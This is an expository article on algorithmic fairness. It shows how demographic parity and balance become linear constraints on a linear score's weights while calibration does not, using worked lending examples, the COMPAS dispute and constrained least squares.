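# Demographic parity, separation and balance as linear constraints on a learned score, and why calibration is not one

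## Scores, groups and the main fairness criteria

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies how a model's outputs differ between groups of people, and which of those differences amount to discrimination. Much of its literature concerns learned scores, which are numbers that a model computes for each person on the basis of past cases. A higher score means that the model assigns a higher probability to some outcome. Lenders use scores to predict repayment, doctors to predict disease, and courts to predict new arrests. Psychometricians have studied similar questions about the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Researchers have proposed dozens of conditions for a score to treat groups alike, most of which are variants of a few ideas. Some of these ideas can be written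 as linear equations in the numbers that a model learns, but calibration, perhaps the most familiar, cannot. This difference matters to anyone who wants to build a score that satisfies them.

### A lender and its score

An imaginary bank has 1,000 loan applicants. It knows each applicant's features x, such as income and payment history, and wants to predict the label Y, which is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if the person would default. Each applicant also belongs to a group A, which in practice is often a race or a sex and here is either group 1 or group 2. The model gives each applicant a score S. To compute a linear score, S = θ·x + b, the model multiplies each feature by its weight in θ, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the intercept. The bank learns θ and b from past borrowers, the only people for whom it knows Y.

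Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the bank's score takes only two values, and that everyone's label eventually comes to light.

| | Score 0.9 | Score 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 405 | 75 | 480 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Group 2, repaid | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| Group 2, defaulted | 10 | 150 | 160 |

Each row is a cell, meaning the people with the same group and label. A group's base rate, written π, is the fraction of its members with the positive outcome. Group 1 has 480 repayers among 600 people, so π = 0.8, and group 2 has 240 among 400, so π = 0.6.

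The imaginary bank turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold t and lending to everyone whose score exceeds it. With t = 0.7, it lends to 450 people in group 1 and 100 in group 2. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give the American FICO credit score as the standard case. Papers on fairness move freely between scores and decisions, so the reader has to check which one a criterion applies to, because a property of the score can disappear after thresholding.

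The mean of the score, E[S], is the sum of everyone's scores divided by the number of people. A conditional mean averages the scores of only those people who meet a condition, which is written after a vertical bar. For example, E[S | A = 1] is the average score in group 1, which is 0.8, and E[S | Y = 1, A = 1] is the average among group 1's repayers, about 0.84. Probabilities use the same notation, so P(Y = 1 | A = 1) is the share of group 1 that repays. The mean of a yes-or-no quantity, coded as 1 and 0, is the share of yeses, so many statements about rates are also statements about means.

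### Criteria that start from the group

Demographic parity requires the score to be independent of the group. Wherever the bank sets its threshold, the same share of each group must clear it:

P(S > t | A = 1) = P(S > t | A = 2) for every t.

The bank's score fails demographic parity by a wide margin, since 75 percent of group 1 scores above 0.7 but only 25 percent of group 2 does. The mean form of parity is weaker. It requires only E[S | A = 1] = E[S | A = 2], so two groups can satisfy it and still have quite different spreads of scores.

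The label appears in neither formula, which is an advantage when the label is unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a criterion that relies on recorded outcomes loses much of its appeal if errors in those outcomes are worse for one group than for another. But leaving out the label also leads to the usual objections to parity. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, observe that a lender can satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. And when base rates differ, parity rules out even a perfect prediction of who will repay.

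Separation answers both complaints by comparing people who have the same label. Among repayers the score must be independent of the group, and likewise among defaulters:

P(S > t | Y = y, A = 1) = P(S > t | Y = y, A = 2) for every t and for both y = 0 and y = 1.

For yes-or-no decisions, Hardt and colleagues named the separation condition equalized odds. It requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of repayers who get loans) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get loans). They call equal true positive rates alone equal opportunity. A perfect predictor always satisfies separation, and *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) still gives this as a reason to use the criterion where base rates differ.

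Real predictors are imperfect, though. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, notes that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so a bank that equalizes them predicts less accurately for some group than it could. In defense of equalizing them, the chapter argues that unequal error rates also cause unequal harm, which may fall on people who are already badly off. Another difficulty is that separation treats Y as a measure of who merits a loan, an assumption that is only as sound as the process that produced Y.

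Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, worked with averages instead of whole distributions. Balance for the positive class, in their statement, requires the people in the positive class to have the same average score in group 1 as in group 2:

E[S | Y = 1, A = 1] = E[S | Y = 1, A = 2].

Balance for the negative class is the matching condition for everyone else:

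E[S | Y = 0, A = 1] = E[S | Y = 0, A = 2].

The two balance conditions together make up the mean form of separation. The imaginary bank violates both. Its repayers average 0.84 in group 1 and 0.65 in group 2, while its defaulters average 0.65 and about 0.53. Defaulters in group 1 therefore get the same average score as repayers in group 2, which is the kind of disparity these conditions are meant to detect. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish balance from parity because balance compares average scores among people with the same true outcome, while parity compares them over whole groups. If the score is a yes-or-no decision, its average is the rate of yes decisions, and balance requires each of the two error rates to be equal across groups.

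### Criteria that start from the score

A loan officer with an application on the desk does not know the label. The officer knows the score and wants to know what it is worth. Sufficiency requires it to be worth the same in every group, in the sense that people with equal scores repay at equal rates:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 2) for every score s.

Calibration within groups requires in addition that this rate be the score itself:

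P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group a.

The bank's score satisfies both sufficiency and calibration. Of the people with a score of 0.9, 405 out of 450 repay in group 1 and 90 out of 100 in group 2, which is 90 percent in each group. Of those with a score of 0.5, half repay in each group. If the bank reported 700 and 600 points instead of 0.9 and 0.5, the score would still satisfy sufficiency but would no longer be calibrated. *Classification* includes a short proof that any score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated by renaming its values.

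Kleinberg and colleagues define calibration using a rule that sorts people into bins, each with a score v. In every group, a fraction v of the people in the bin should, in expectation, belong to the positive class. They argue that if a score of 0.9 means 90 percent in one group and 70 percent in the other, a decision-maker who knows this has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently. Even when calibration holds, a score of 0.9 describes the set of people who received it, not any one of them. Calibration also implies a weaker property called mean calibration, which requires the mean score in each group to equal the group's base rate, as Benger and Ligett (2026) derive in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. The bank's scores satisfy it, with group averages of 0.8 and 0.6.

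Actual credit scores resemble the imaginary one. *Classification* examines Federal Reserve data from 2003 on 174,047 people, with a credit score from 0 to 100 and a record of serious delinquency, such as a payment 90 days late. The distribution of scores depends strongly on race, so parity fails. Yet at any given score, the racial groups' repayment rates are close enough that relabelling the scores would make them roughly calibrated in each group. When thresholds are set to equalize acceptance rates, the false positive rate for Black borrowers is more than three times the rate for Asian borrowers, so the objection to parity also applies to real data.

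If a score satisfies parity or separation, so does any decision made by applying one threshold to everyone. Benger and Ligett stress that thresholding even a perfectly calibrated score generally does not preserve sufficiency, because the people above the threshold have a mix of scores, and that mix varies by group. The imaginary bank's decisions keep sufficiency only because its score has two values, so a threshold between them only relabels them.

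### The two directions, and the COMPAS dispute

Every figure so far comes from the same eight counts, divided by different totals. Parity, separation and balance condition on the group, or on the group and the label, and they describe the score. In group 1, 405 of the 480 repayers (84 percent) have a score of 0.9, compared with 90 of 240 (38 percent) in group 2. Sufficiency and calibration condition on the group and the score, and they describe the label. Dividing the same 405 and 90 by the number of people in each group with a score of 0.9 gives 90 percent in both groups. *Classification* calls the move from one kind of rate to the other "swapping event and condition". Mitchell and colleagues associate the first kind with a person who would repay, who cares how the bank treats people who would repay, and the second with the bank, which cannot see the label and cares what its scores predict.

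The best-known public dispute about fairness in scoring was largely about whether to compare scores among people with the same outcome or outcomes among people with the same score. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, so the "positive" outcome here is the bad one. In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years, counting any score above 4 as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that 45 percent of the black defendants with no new arrest had a higher-risk score, against 23 percent of the white ones. Among defendants who reoffended, 28 percent of the black and 48 percent of the white defendants had a low score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a higher-risk score meant about the same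 for both groups, and in ProPublica's own counts 63 percent of the black and 59 percent of the white defendants with such a score reoffended. Other analysts found the tool calibrated within groups. Kleinberg and colleagues read the critics as pointing to failures of balance and the defenders as pointing to calibration. Both sets of figures can be right because they use different denominators. The 805 black defendants with a higher-risk score and no new arrest are 45 percent of the black defendants without a new arrest but 37 percent of the black defendants with a higher-risk score. In ProPublica's data the base rates are 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and when base rates differ no imperfect score can satisfy both balance and calibration. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* later brought this result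 to a wide audience.

### Linear equations and the two claims

Direction also bears on how a bank could impose a criterion while it is still choosing its weights. An equation is linear in an unknown w if w appears in it only multiplied by a fixed number. So 3w + 2 = 11 is linear and w² = 9 is not. With several unknowns, each has its own fixed multiplier and the products simply add up, as in 3w₁ − 2w₂ = 4; a term like w₁w₂ would spoil it. Linear equations are easy to solve, even many at a time, and the point halfway between two solutions is always another solution. (The equation w² = 9 has the solutions 3 and −3, and halfway between them lies 0, which does not solve it.)

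In a linear constraint on a linear score, the unknowns are θ and b, and their coefficients must come from the data. If the bank conditions on group and label, it knows which people to average over before choosing any weights. If it conditions on the score, the people in each average depend on the weights, because changing the weights moves people from one score to another. This suggests two claims that still need to be proved. The first is that the mean forms of parity and separation are linear equations in θ and b. The second is that no fixed set of linear equations in θ and b expresses calibration within groups.

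In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) present a method for training yes-or-no classifiers under any fairness criterion that takes the form of linear inequalities between conditional means. The condition may involve the features, the group and the label, but not the classifier. Parity, equalized odds and both kinds of balance fit this form, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) writes equalized odds the same way for problems with more than two classes. Agarwal and colleagues explain that calibration does not fit because its condition would have to depend on the classifier. Their one-sentence argument shows that the usual way of writing calibration breaks their rule, but it leaves open whether some other set of linear equations has exactly the same solutions.

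## How equal average scores become linear equations in the weights

The average of a linear score over a set of people depends on those people only through their average features. To see why, take any n people and write x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the features of person i. Every weight in θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … is the same for everyone, so it comes out of the sum over people, and b averages to itself:

(1/n) Σᵢ (θ·x⁽ⁱ⁾ + b) = θ·((1/n) Σᵢ x⁽ⁱ⁾) + b = θ·μ + b.

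Here μ is the vector of average features. Suppose a score is 2 × income + 3 × years as a customer + 1. A group with an average income of 4 and an average of 5 years as a customer has an average score of 8 + 15 + 1 = 24. This average is the same whether everyone in the group earns 4 or half earn 8 and the rest earn nothing.

### One equation for parity, two for balance

Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the average features of the two groups. The mean form of demographic parity requires θ·μ₁ + b = θ·μ₂ + b. Subtracting the right side from the left gives

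θ·(μ₁ − μ₂) = 0.

The coefficients in this equation are the entries of μ₁ − μ₂, which the bank can compute before choosing any weights. The intercept b cancels because adding, say, ten points to everyone's score doesn't change the difference between the group averages, so parity doesn't constrain b.

Balance needs the same calculation on smaller sets of people. Write μ₁⁺ for the average features of group 1's positive cell, μ₁⁻ for its negative cell, and likewise for group 2. Equal averages within each class then mean

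θ·(μ₁⁺ − μ₂⁺) = 0 and θ·(μ₁⁻ − μ₂⁻) = 0.

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, derive the equation for the positive class from a more general requirement, that a model's average loss on positive cases be the same in both groups. This requirement is equal opportunity if the loss counts mistakes, and equal average scores if the loss is a linear function of the score. They also show that equal average scores require the vector of weights to be perpendicular to the vector that joins the two groups' average positive cases.

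An example with three features, in arbitrary units, illustrates the equations. Group 1 has a base rate of 0.5 and group 2 a base rate of 0.25.

| Cell | Share of its group | Average features |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, positive | 0.5 | (3, 1, 2) |
| Group 1, negative | 0.5 | (1, 0, 1) |
| Group 2, positive | 0.25 | (2, 2, 2) |
| Group 2, negative | 0.75 | (0, 0, 2) |

A group's average is the average of its two cells, weighted by their shares. So μ₁ = (2, 0.5, 1.5) and μ₂ = (0.5, 0.5, 2), which gives μ₁ − μ₂ = (1.5, 0, −0.5). Parity therefore requires 1.5θ₁ − 0.5θ₃ = 0, or θ₃ = 3θ₁. Parity doesn't constrain θ₂, because the groups have the same average on the second feature.

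Balance requires θ₁ = θ₂ because the average features of the two groups' positive cells differ by (1, −1, 0), and θ₁ = θ₃ because those of the negative cells differ by (1, 0, −1). The weights must then be a multiple of (1, 1, 1). With θ = (1, 1, 1) and b = 0, the average score in both groups is 6 for positives and 2 for negatives.

It is convenient to write the difference vectors as the rows of a matrix C. For balance in the example, the rows are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Multiplying C by θ means taking the dot product of each row with θ, so every criterion in this family takes the form

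Cθ = 0.

Only the rows of the matrix change from one criterion to another. Oneto and Chiappa (2020) write the same equation in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, but with the difference vectors as the columns of a matrix that is then transposed.

The scores that the equations permit depend heavily on whether x includes the group itself. Oneto and Chiappa discuss a model of a music degree in which aptitude M determines a student's final test result, Y = γM. The entrance test X = αS + βM also depends on sex, written S in this example only, because the examiners mark women down. Aptitude does not differ by sex. A score built from X alone has one weight, and parity requires that weight to be zero, since average entrance results differ between men and women. If sex is also a feature, parity requires αθ_X + θ_S = 0. The weights that best predict Y, θ_X = γ/β and θ_S = −αγ/β, satisfy this equation.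 The weight on sex cancels the examiners' bias, so the score equals γM and predicts Y perfectly. But many laws restrict decisions that rest on a protected attribute, and a lender bound by them has to leave the attribute out of x and use it only to compute the rows of C.

### The covariance form

*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) reaches the parity equation by a different route. The paper seeks classifiers that respect the "80 percent rule" of US employment law, which compares the acceptance rates of two groups. The ratio of these rates is awkward to optimize as a function of the weights, so the paper replaces it with the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For a linear classifier, the paper takes the signed distance to be the linear score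 itself.

For two groups, zero covariance and equal averages are the same condition. Let z be 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for members of group 2, and let p be group 1's share of the population, so that z averages p. The covariance is the average of (z − p)S. Members of group 1 contribute p × (1 − p) times their average score. Members of group 2 contribute (1 − p) × (−p) times theirs. Adding the two contributions gives

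Cov(z, S) = p(1 − p) (E[S | A = 1] − E[S | A = 2]) = p(1 − p) θ·(μ₁ − μ₂).

As long as both groups have members, p(1 − p) is not zero, so the covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal. Zafar and colleagues absorb the intercept into θ by giving everyone an extra feature equal to 1. That feature has the same average in every group, so its entry in μ₁ − μ₂ is zero and the intercept cancels as before. Balance has a covariance form too. Donini and colleagues note that their condition makes the score uncorrelated with the group among people with a positive label.

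With more than two groups, the coding of the group matters. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept from the features that a neural network computes, includes a one-line proof of the general identity. Give each group g its own indicator z_g, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Then for any feature x_j,

Cov(x_j, z_g) = P(A = g) (E[x_j | A = g] − E[x_j]).

All the covariances are zero if and only if every group has the same average features. Three groups cannot be coded with a single number, because the covariance between code and score can be zero even when the average scores differ. This happens, for example, when groups of equal size have codes 1, 2 and 3 and average scores 0, 1 and 0. Age in years raises the same problem, since a score that is low for the young and the old but high in between can have zero covariance with it. In their experiment on a bank's marketing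 data, Zafar and colleagues used a yes-or-no attribute for whether a person's age was between 25 and 60.

The two forms are no longer equivalent once the bank allows some slack. A limit of c on the covariance allows a gap in average scores of up to c/(p(1 − p)). When each group is half the population, that is 4c. For a group that makes up 0.8 percent of the population, like the racial category "Other" in the census income data that Zafar and colleagues used, it is about 126c. The same covariance limit therefore allows a much larger gap in average scores for small groups than for large ones.

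Their remark that equal acceptance rates in two groups make the covariance close to zero in a large enough sample does not hold in general. Suppose group 1's scores are 3 and −1 in equal numbers and group 2's are 1 and −1 in equal numbers. A threshold at zero accepts half of each group, but the average scores are 1 and 0, so the covariance does not approach zero as the sample grows.

The bank can also use the covariance identity to achieve parity by changing the features instead of θ. If all groups have the same average features, the parity rows of C contain only zeros, and every linear score satisfies the mean form of parity. *LEACE* gives a formula for the smallest edit to the features, in mean squared distance, that makes these averages equal. With two groups, the edit removes at most one direction from the data, just as the parity equation removes at most one degree of freedom from θ.

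### How many equations, and what they leave

With G groups, the bank can choose one as a reference and require each of the others to have the same average score. All the groups then match each other, so parity takes G − 1 equations. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) gives the same count for yes-or-no decisions. Balance repeats the comparison in each of K classes, and the mean form of equal opportunity makes it only in the positive class.

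| Criterion | Equations | 2 groups, 2 classes | 5 groups, 2 classes | 5 groups, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | G − 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean form of equal opportunity | G − 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Balance | K(G − 1) | 2 | 8 | 40 |

Papers often list more equations than this because some of their comparisons are redundant. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the overall average, which gives G equations for parity and 2G for equalized odds. One of the parity equations is redundant because the groups' deviations from the overall average, weighted by group size, add up to zero. For equalized odds the same holds within each class, so two of the 2G equations are redundant. Oneto and Chiappa compare every ordered pair of groups in every class, including each group with itself. For three groups and two classes, this gives 18 difference vectors, of which six are zero and at most four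 of the rest are independent. Redundant rows do not change which weights solve Cθ = 0, though some numerical methods handle them badly.

Each independent row of C removes one dimension from the space of possible weights. If the score has d features and C has r independent rows, the solutions form a space of dimension d − r, and the intercept is still free. In the three-feature example, parity leaves a plane of possible weights and balance leaves a line. Oneto and Chiappa solve the equation for one weight and substitute it into the score. Under parity in the example, θ₁ = θ₃/3, so the score becomes θ₂x₂ + θ₃(x₃ + x₁/3) + b. This is a linear score with two features, x₂ and x₃ + x₁/3, and each has the same average in both groups.

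The data may make C smaller than the table suggests. If the difference between group 1's and group 2's average features is the same for positives as for negatives, the two balance rows coincide and balance removes only one dimension. This rarely happens exactly. Even when two groups have identical averages in the population, a sample will show small chance differences, and an exact constraint removes a dimension to cancel them. If there are as many independent rows as features, the only solution is θ = 0, and everyone receives the score b. With five groups and two classes, this can happen with eight features. Oneto and Chiappa note for a related method that a tolerance may be necessary when the difference vectors span the whole feature space.

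The number of equations also grows quickly with several protected attributes. Suppose a lender wants equal average scores across two sexes and across five racial groups. Treating the attributes separately takes 1 + 4 = 5 equations, but these do not guarantee equal averages for, say, women of one race and men of another. Treating each of the ten combinations as a group takes 9 equations for parity and 18 for balance, and some of the averages are then computed from very few people.

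### When the label is continuous

All of this assumes that the label takes only a few values. If the label is an income or a length of hospital stay, almost no two people share a value, and the cell for group 1 members with a given income may hold a single person. Requiring balance at every value would give more equations than the score has weights.

Oneto and Chiappa divide the range of the label into K intervals and treat labels in the same interval as indistinguishable. They say the choice of intervals depends on the application. Wide intervals treat more widely differing labels as the same, while narrow intervals produce many equations and small cells. With 1,000 people, two groups and 50 intervals, a cell contains ten people on average and balance requires 50 equations.

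When an interval is wide, the groups may have different average labels within it. Suppose that, among people who earn between 20,000 and 30,000 dollars, group 1 averages 26,000 and group 2 averages 24,000. A score that predicts everyone's income perfectly then violates the condition, because the groups' average scores in this interval differ by 2,000. One of the main arguments for balance with a yes-or-no label is that a perfect prediction always satisfies it, and this argument does not hold for the binned version.

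Comparing average errors (score minus label) instead of average scores fixes this. The equation for this interval becomes θ·(difference in average features) = 2,000. It is still linear in θ, but it has the form Cθ = r with a nonzero right-hand side, and a perfect prediction satisfies it. Oneto and Chiappa start from the score minus the label when they treat regression, but their matrix equation drops the difference in average labels, which is consistent with treating all labels in an interval as the same.

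### Linear in the score and linear in the weights

When a paper describes parity or equalized odds as a linear constraint, the constraint may be linear only in the scores, which is a weaker condition than Cθ = 0. The average score of a fixed set of n people is the sum of their scores, each multiplied by 1/n. So if the unknowns are the scores, one for each person, equal averages are linear equations for any model, including a neural network or a decision tree.

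Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019) use linearity in this sense in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*. They take the scores of an existing classifier and look for new scores under constraints that are linear in conditional averages, such as the mean forms of parity and separation. Their method does not depend on the form of the original model. Zeng and colleagues write the parity gap as an average over the whole population in which each person's probability of a yes decision has a fixed multiplier. This multiplier is one over the group's share of the population, positive for one group and negative for the other. For equal opportunity, it also depends on how likely the person is to have a positive label. The gap is linear in both cases because the multipliers come from the population and not from the classifier.

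To give linear equations in the weights, the score must also be linear in the weights. For example, a tiny network with one feature x and two weights v and w might have the score S = vwx, which is not linear in the weights. If the groups have different averages of x, parity requires vw = 0. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy this, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), does not. The midpoint of any two solutions to a set of linear equations is also a solution, so no linear equations in v and w can have exactly these solutions. Averaging the two networks' scores for each person does preserve parity, because the constraint is still linear in the scores.

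The score can be a nonlinear function of income and age and still be linear in the weights. The bank can add income squared, or income times age, to the list of features, and the derivation still holds with the group averages of the expanded list. The bank must fix the features before it chooses the weights, because if the fitting procedure can also change the features, μ₁ − μ₂ changes along with the weights.

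Kernel methods extend this idea to a larger, possibly infinite-dimensional, feature space. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two people are and equals a dot product in that space. The score is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x⁽ⁱ⁾, x), with one coefficient αᵢ for each person in the training data. In Donini and colleagues' kernel version of equal opportunity, the fixed multiplier on each αᵢ is person i's average similarity to the positive cases in one group minus their average similarity to those in the other. The constraint is therefore one linear equation in the α's, even though the score may be a very irregular function of x. Zafar and colleagues also give a kernel version of their covariance constraint.

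The same rule applies to part of a neural network. The last layer usually applies a linear function to features computed by the earlier layers, so if those layers are frozen, the parity equation is linear in the last layer's weights. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, constrain the features instead. They study networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as people in a social network, and force the groups' average features to be equal before the last layer. When the output is a linear function of those features, as in their regression task, the gap in average predictions is at most the size of the output weights times the distance between the groups' average features. Equal average features therefore make the gap zero, as it was in their experiments. A curved output function, such as the sigmoid that turns a linear score into a probability, adds a term to this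 bound for the spread within each group.

### Parity and balance together

The balanced score in the three-feature example, θ = (1, 1, 1), does not satisfy parity. The average score is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 in group 1 and 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 in group 2. Parity adds the equation θ₃ = 3θ₁ to θ₁ = θ₂ = θ₃, and only θ = 0 satisfies them all. The table gives the averages for each combination of constraints, with b = 0.

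| Constraints | Weights, up to scale | Positives, group 1 / group 2 | Negatives, group 1 / group 2 | Whole group, 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity only (one solution of many) | (1, 0, 3) | 9 / 8 | 4 / 6 | 6.5 / 6.5 |
| Parity and balance for positives | (1, 1, 3) | 10 / 10 | 4 / 6 | 7 / 7 |
| Parity and balance for negatives | (0, 1, 0) | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Balance for both classes | (1, 1, 1) | 6 / 6 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 3 |
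| All three | (0, 0, 0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

A score can satisfy parity and either half of balance and still separate positives from negatives. Imposing all three constraints removes that separation. With three features, the three equations usually force every weight to zero, and adding a fourth feature would not restore the separation.

To prove this, suppose a score satisfies balance, and write m⁺ for the average score of positives and m⁻ for the average score of negatives, which are now the same in both groups. A group with base rate π has an average score of πm⁺ + (1 − π)m⁻, or m⁻ + π(m⁺ − m⁻). Subtracting group 2's average from group 1's gives

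E[S | A = 1] − E[S | A = 2] = (π₁ − π₂)(m⁺ − m⁻).

Under balance, the parity gap is the difference in base rates times the gap between the class averages. In the example this is 0.25 × 4 = 1. For parity to hold too, either the groups must have the same base rate, or positives and negatives must receive the same average score, which defeats the purpose of a score. The proof does not assume that the score is linear, so it also applies to more flexible models. With a fourth feature, nonzero weights may satisfy all three equations, but they give all four cells the same average.

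If balance does not hold, the parity gap has two further parts:

parity gap = π₁ × (gap among positives) + (1 − π₁) × (gap among negatives) + (π₁ − π₂) × (group 2's gap between classes).

The imaginary bank with the two-valued score has a parity gap of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Average scores differ between groups by 0.1875 for repayers and 0.125 for defaulters, and these differences contribute 0.8 × 0.1875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.175 to the gap. The difference in base rates contributes the remaining 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025. Most of this bank's parity gap therefore comes from its violations of balance. When base rates differ, a score can still satisfy parity if the gaps within classes offset the part that comes from base rates. The weights (1, 0, 3) satisfy parity this way, with group 1's positives scoring 1 point higher than group 2's and its negatives scoring 2 points lower.

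With more groups, counting each criterion's equations separately gives more than are needed. Balance across two classes takes 2(G − 1) equations. Once balance holds, each parity equation reduces to (a difference in base rates) × (m⁺ − m⁻) = 0, so together the parity equations add only one new condition, m⁺ = m⁻. Five groups therefore need nine equations instead of twelve.

With three or more classes, the conflict between balance and parity can disappear. Suppose the label is 0, 1 or 2, with shares of 20, 60 and 20 percent in group 1 and 40, 20 and 40 percent in group 2. A score with class averages of 0, 1 and 2 in both groups satisfies balance. It also satisfies parity, because its overall average is 1 in both groups. These overall averages match because the groups have the same average label and the score's class averages rise in equal steps.

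He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a version of the two-class result for features instead of scores. They study embeddings, the feature vectors that a neural network computes from an image, which hospitals increasingly share in place of the images. A hospital might want to share embeddings that help detect a collapsed lung but do not reveal who has a chest tube. Editing the embeddings so that patients with and without a tube have the same average gives every linear score parity between the two groups. Making the averages agree separately among patients with the diagnosis and among those without it gives every linear score balance. They prove that if tube and diagnosis are associated, no edit can do both and still allow a linear score to have different averages for sick and healthy patients.

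In their experiments on chest X-rays, the edit from *LEACE* equalized only the overall averages. An attacker could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear predictions of the diagnosis became worse. An edit that equalizes averages within each diagnosis recovered most of that loss and kept tube detection within a margin the researchers had set in advance.

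## Fitting a score under the constraints

Many sets of weights satisfy Cθ = 0, and the bank wants the set that predicts best. If it judges predictions by the sum of squared errors on past borrowers, it can compute the best weights with one formula. Other measures of error require an iterative algorithm, but the constraints barely make the search harder.

### Constrained least squares

The matrix X holds the past borrowers' features, with one row per person, and the vector y holds their labels. We subtract the average from each column of X and from y, which removes the intercept b from the problem. The bank can set b afterwards so that the average score equals the average label. Least squares chooses the θ that minimizes ‖y − Xθ‖², the sum of squared errors. With H = XᵀX, the unconstrained solution is θ̂ = H⁻¹Xᵀy, provided no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

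Any other weights θ have a sum of squared errors that is larger by (θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂). The bank therefore looks for the weights that satisfy Cθ = 0 and make this increase as small as possible. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this into a problem without constraints. It multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, its multiplier, and adds the products to the objective. With the multipliers in a vector λ, and half the increase as the objective to save a factor of 2 later, the sum is

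½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) + λᵀCθ.

At the solution the derivative with respect to θ is zero, so H(θ − θ̂) + Cᵀλ = 0, or θ = θ̂ − H⁻¹Cᵀλ. Substituting this into Cθ = 0 gives λ = (CH⁻¹Cᵀ)⁻¹Cθ̂, and therefore

θ = θ̂ − H⁻¹Cᵀ(CH⁻¹Cᵀ)⁻¹Cθ̂.

The last factor, Cθ̂, contains the gaps in average score that the unconstrained weights produce. If these are all zero, the formula returns θ̂ unchanged. The middle inverse exists only if the rows of C are linearly independent, so the bank must first drop any redundant rows. If the constraint is Cθ = r instead, Cθ̂ − r replaces Cθ̂.

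Take the three-feature example again, with unconstrained weights θ̂ = (2, 1, 0) and H equal to the identity matrix. (These values keep the arithmetic short and do not come from a real fit.) The parity row is C = (1.5, 0, −0.5), so Cθ̂ = 3 and CCᵀ = 2.5. The multiplier is 3/2.5 = 1.2, and the new weights are

(2, 1, 0) − 1.2 × (1.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.2, 1, 0.6).

For balance, the constraint rows are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), so the score must be a multiple of (1, 1, 1). The multiple closest to (2, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 1).

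| Constraint | Weights | Positives, group 1 / group 2 | Negatives, group 1 / group 2 | Whole group, 1 / 2 | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 7 / 6 | 2 / 0 | 4.5 / 1.5 | 0 |
| Parity | (0.2, 1, 0.6) | 2.8 / 3.6 | 0.8 / 1.2 | 1.8 / 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Parity gap of at most 1 | (0.8, 1, 0.4) | 4.2 / 4.4 | 1.2 / 0.8 | 2.7 / 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Balance | (1, 1, 1) | 6 / 6 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 2 |

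Under parity both groups average 1.8, but the positives average 2.8 in group 1 and 3.6 in group 2. The constraint has moved group 1's positives from 1 point ahead to 0.8 behind. Balance increases squared error less than parity does in this example, even though it imposes two equations and parity only one. The increase depends on how far θ̂ lies from the permitted weights, and here (2, 1, 0) is closer to the balanced ones.

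"Far" is measured by H, which counts a change in some weights more heavily than the same change in others. Suppose the first feature varied more, so that the first diagonal entry of H were 4 instead of 1. Changing θ₁ would then worsen the predictions more. The parity solution would become about (0.62, 1, 1.85), which keeps more of the first weight and raises the third further to compensate.

### Other losses, tolerances and penalties

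For yes-or-no labels, the bank would more likely use logistic regression, which treats the linear score as the log-odds of repayment. It has no closed-form solution, but its loss is convex, as in least squares. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill ends up at the best value.

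The constraint Cθ = 0 preserves this property, because every point between two of its solutions is another solution. The bank can remove the constraint by substitution and run standard logistic regression on fewer features. The constraint equalizes average log-odds, but the average probabilities may still differ.

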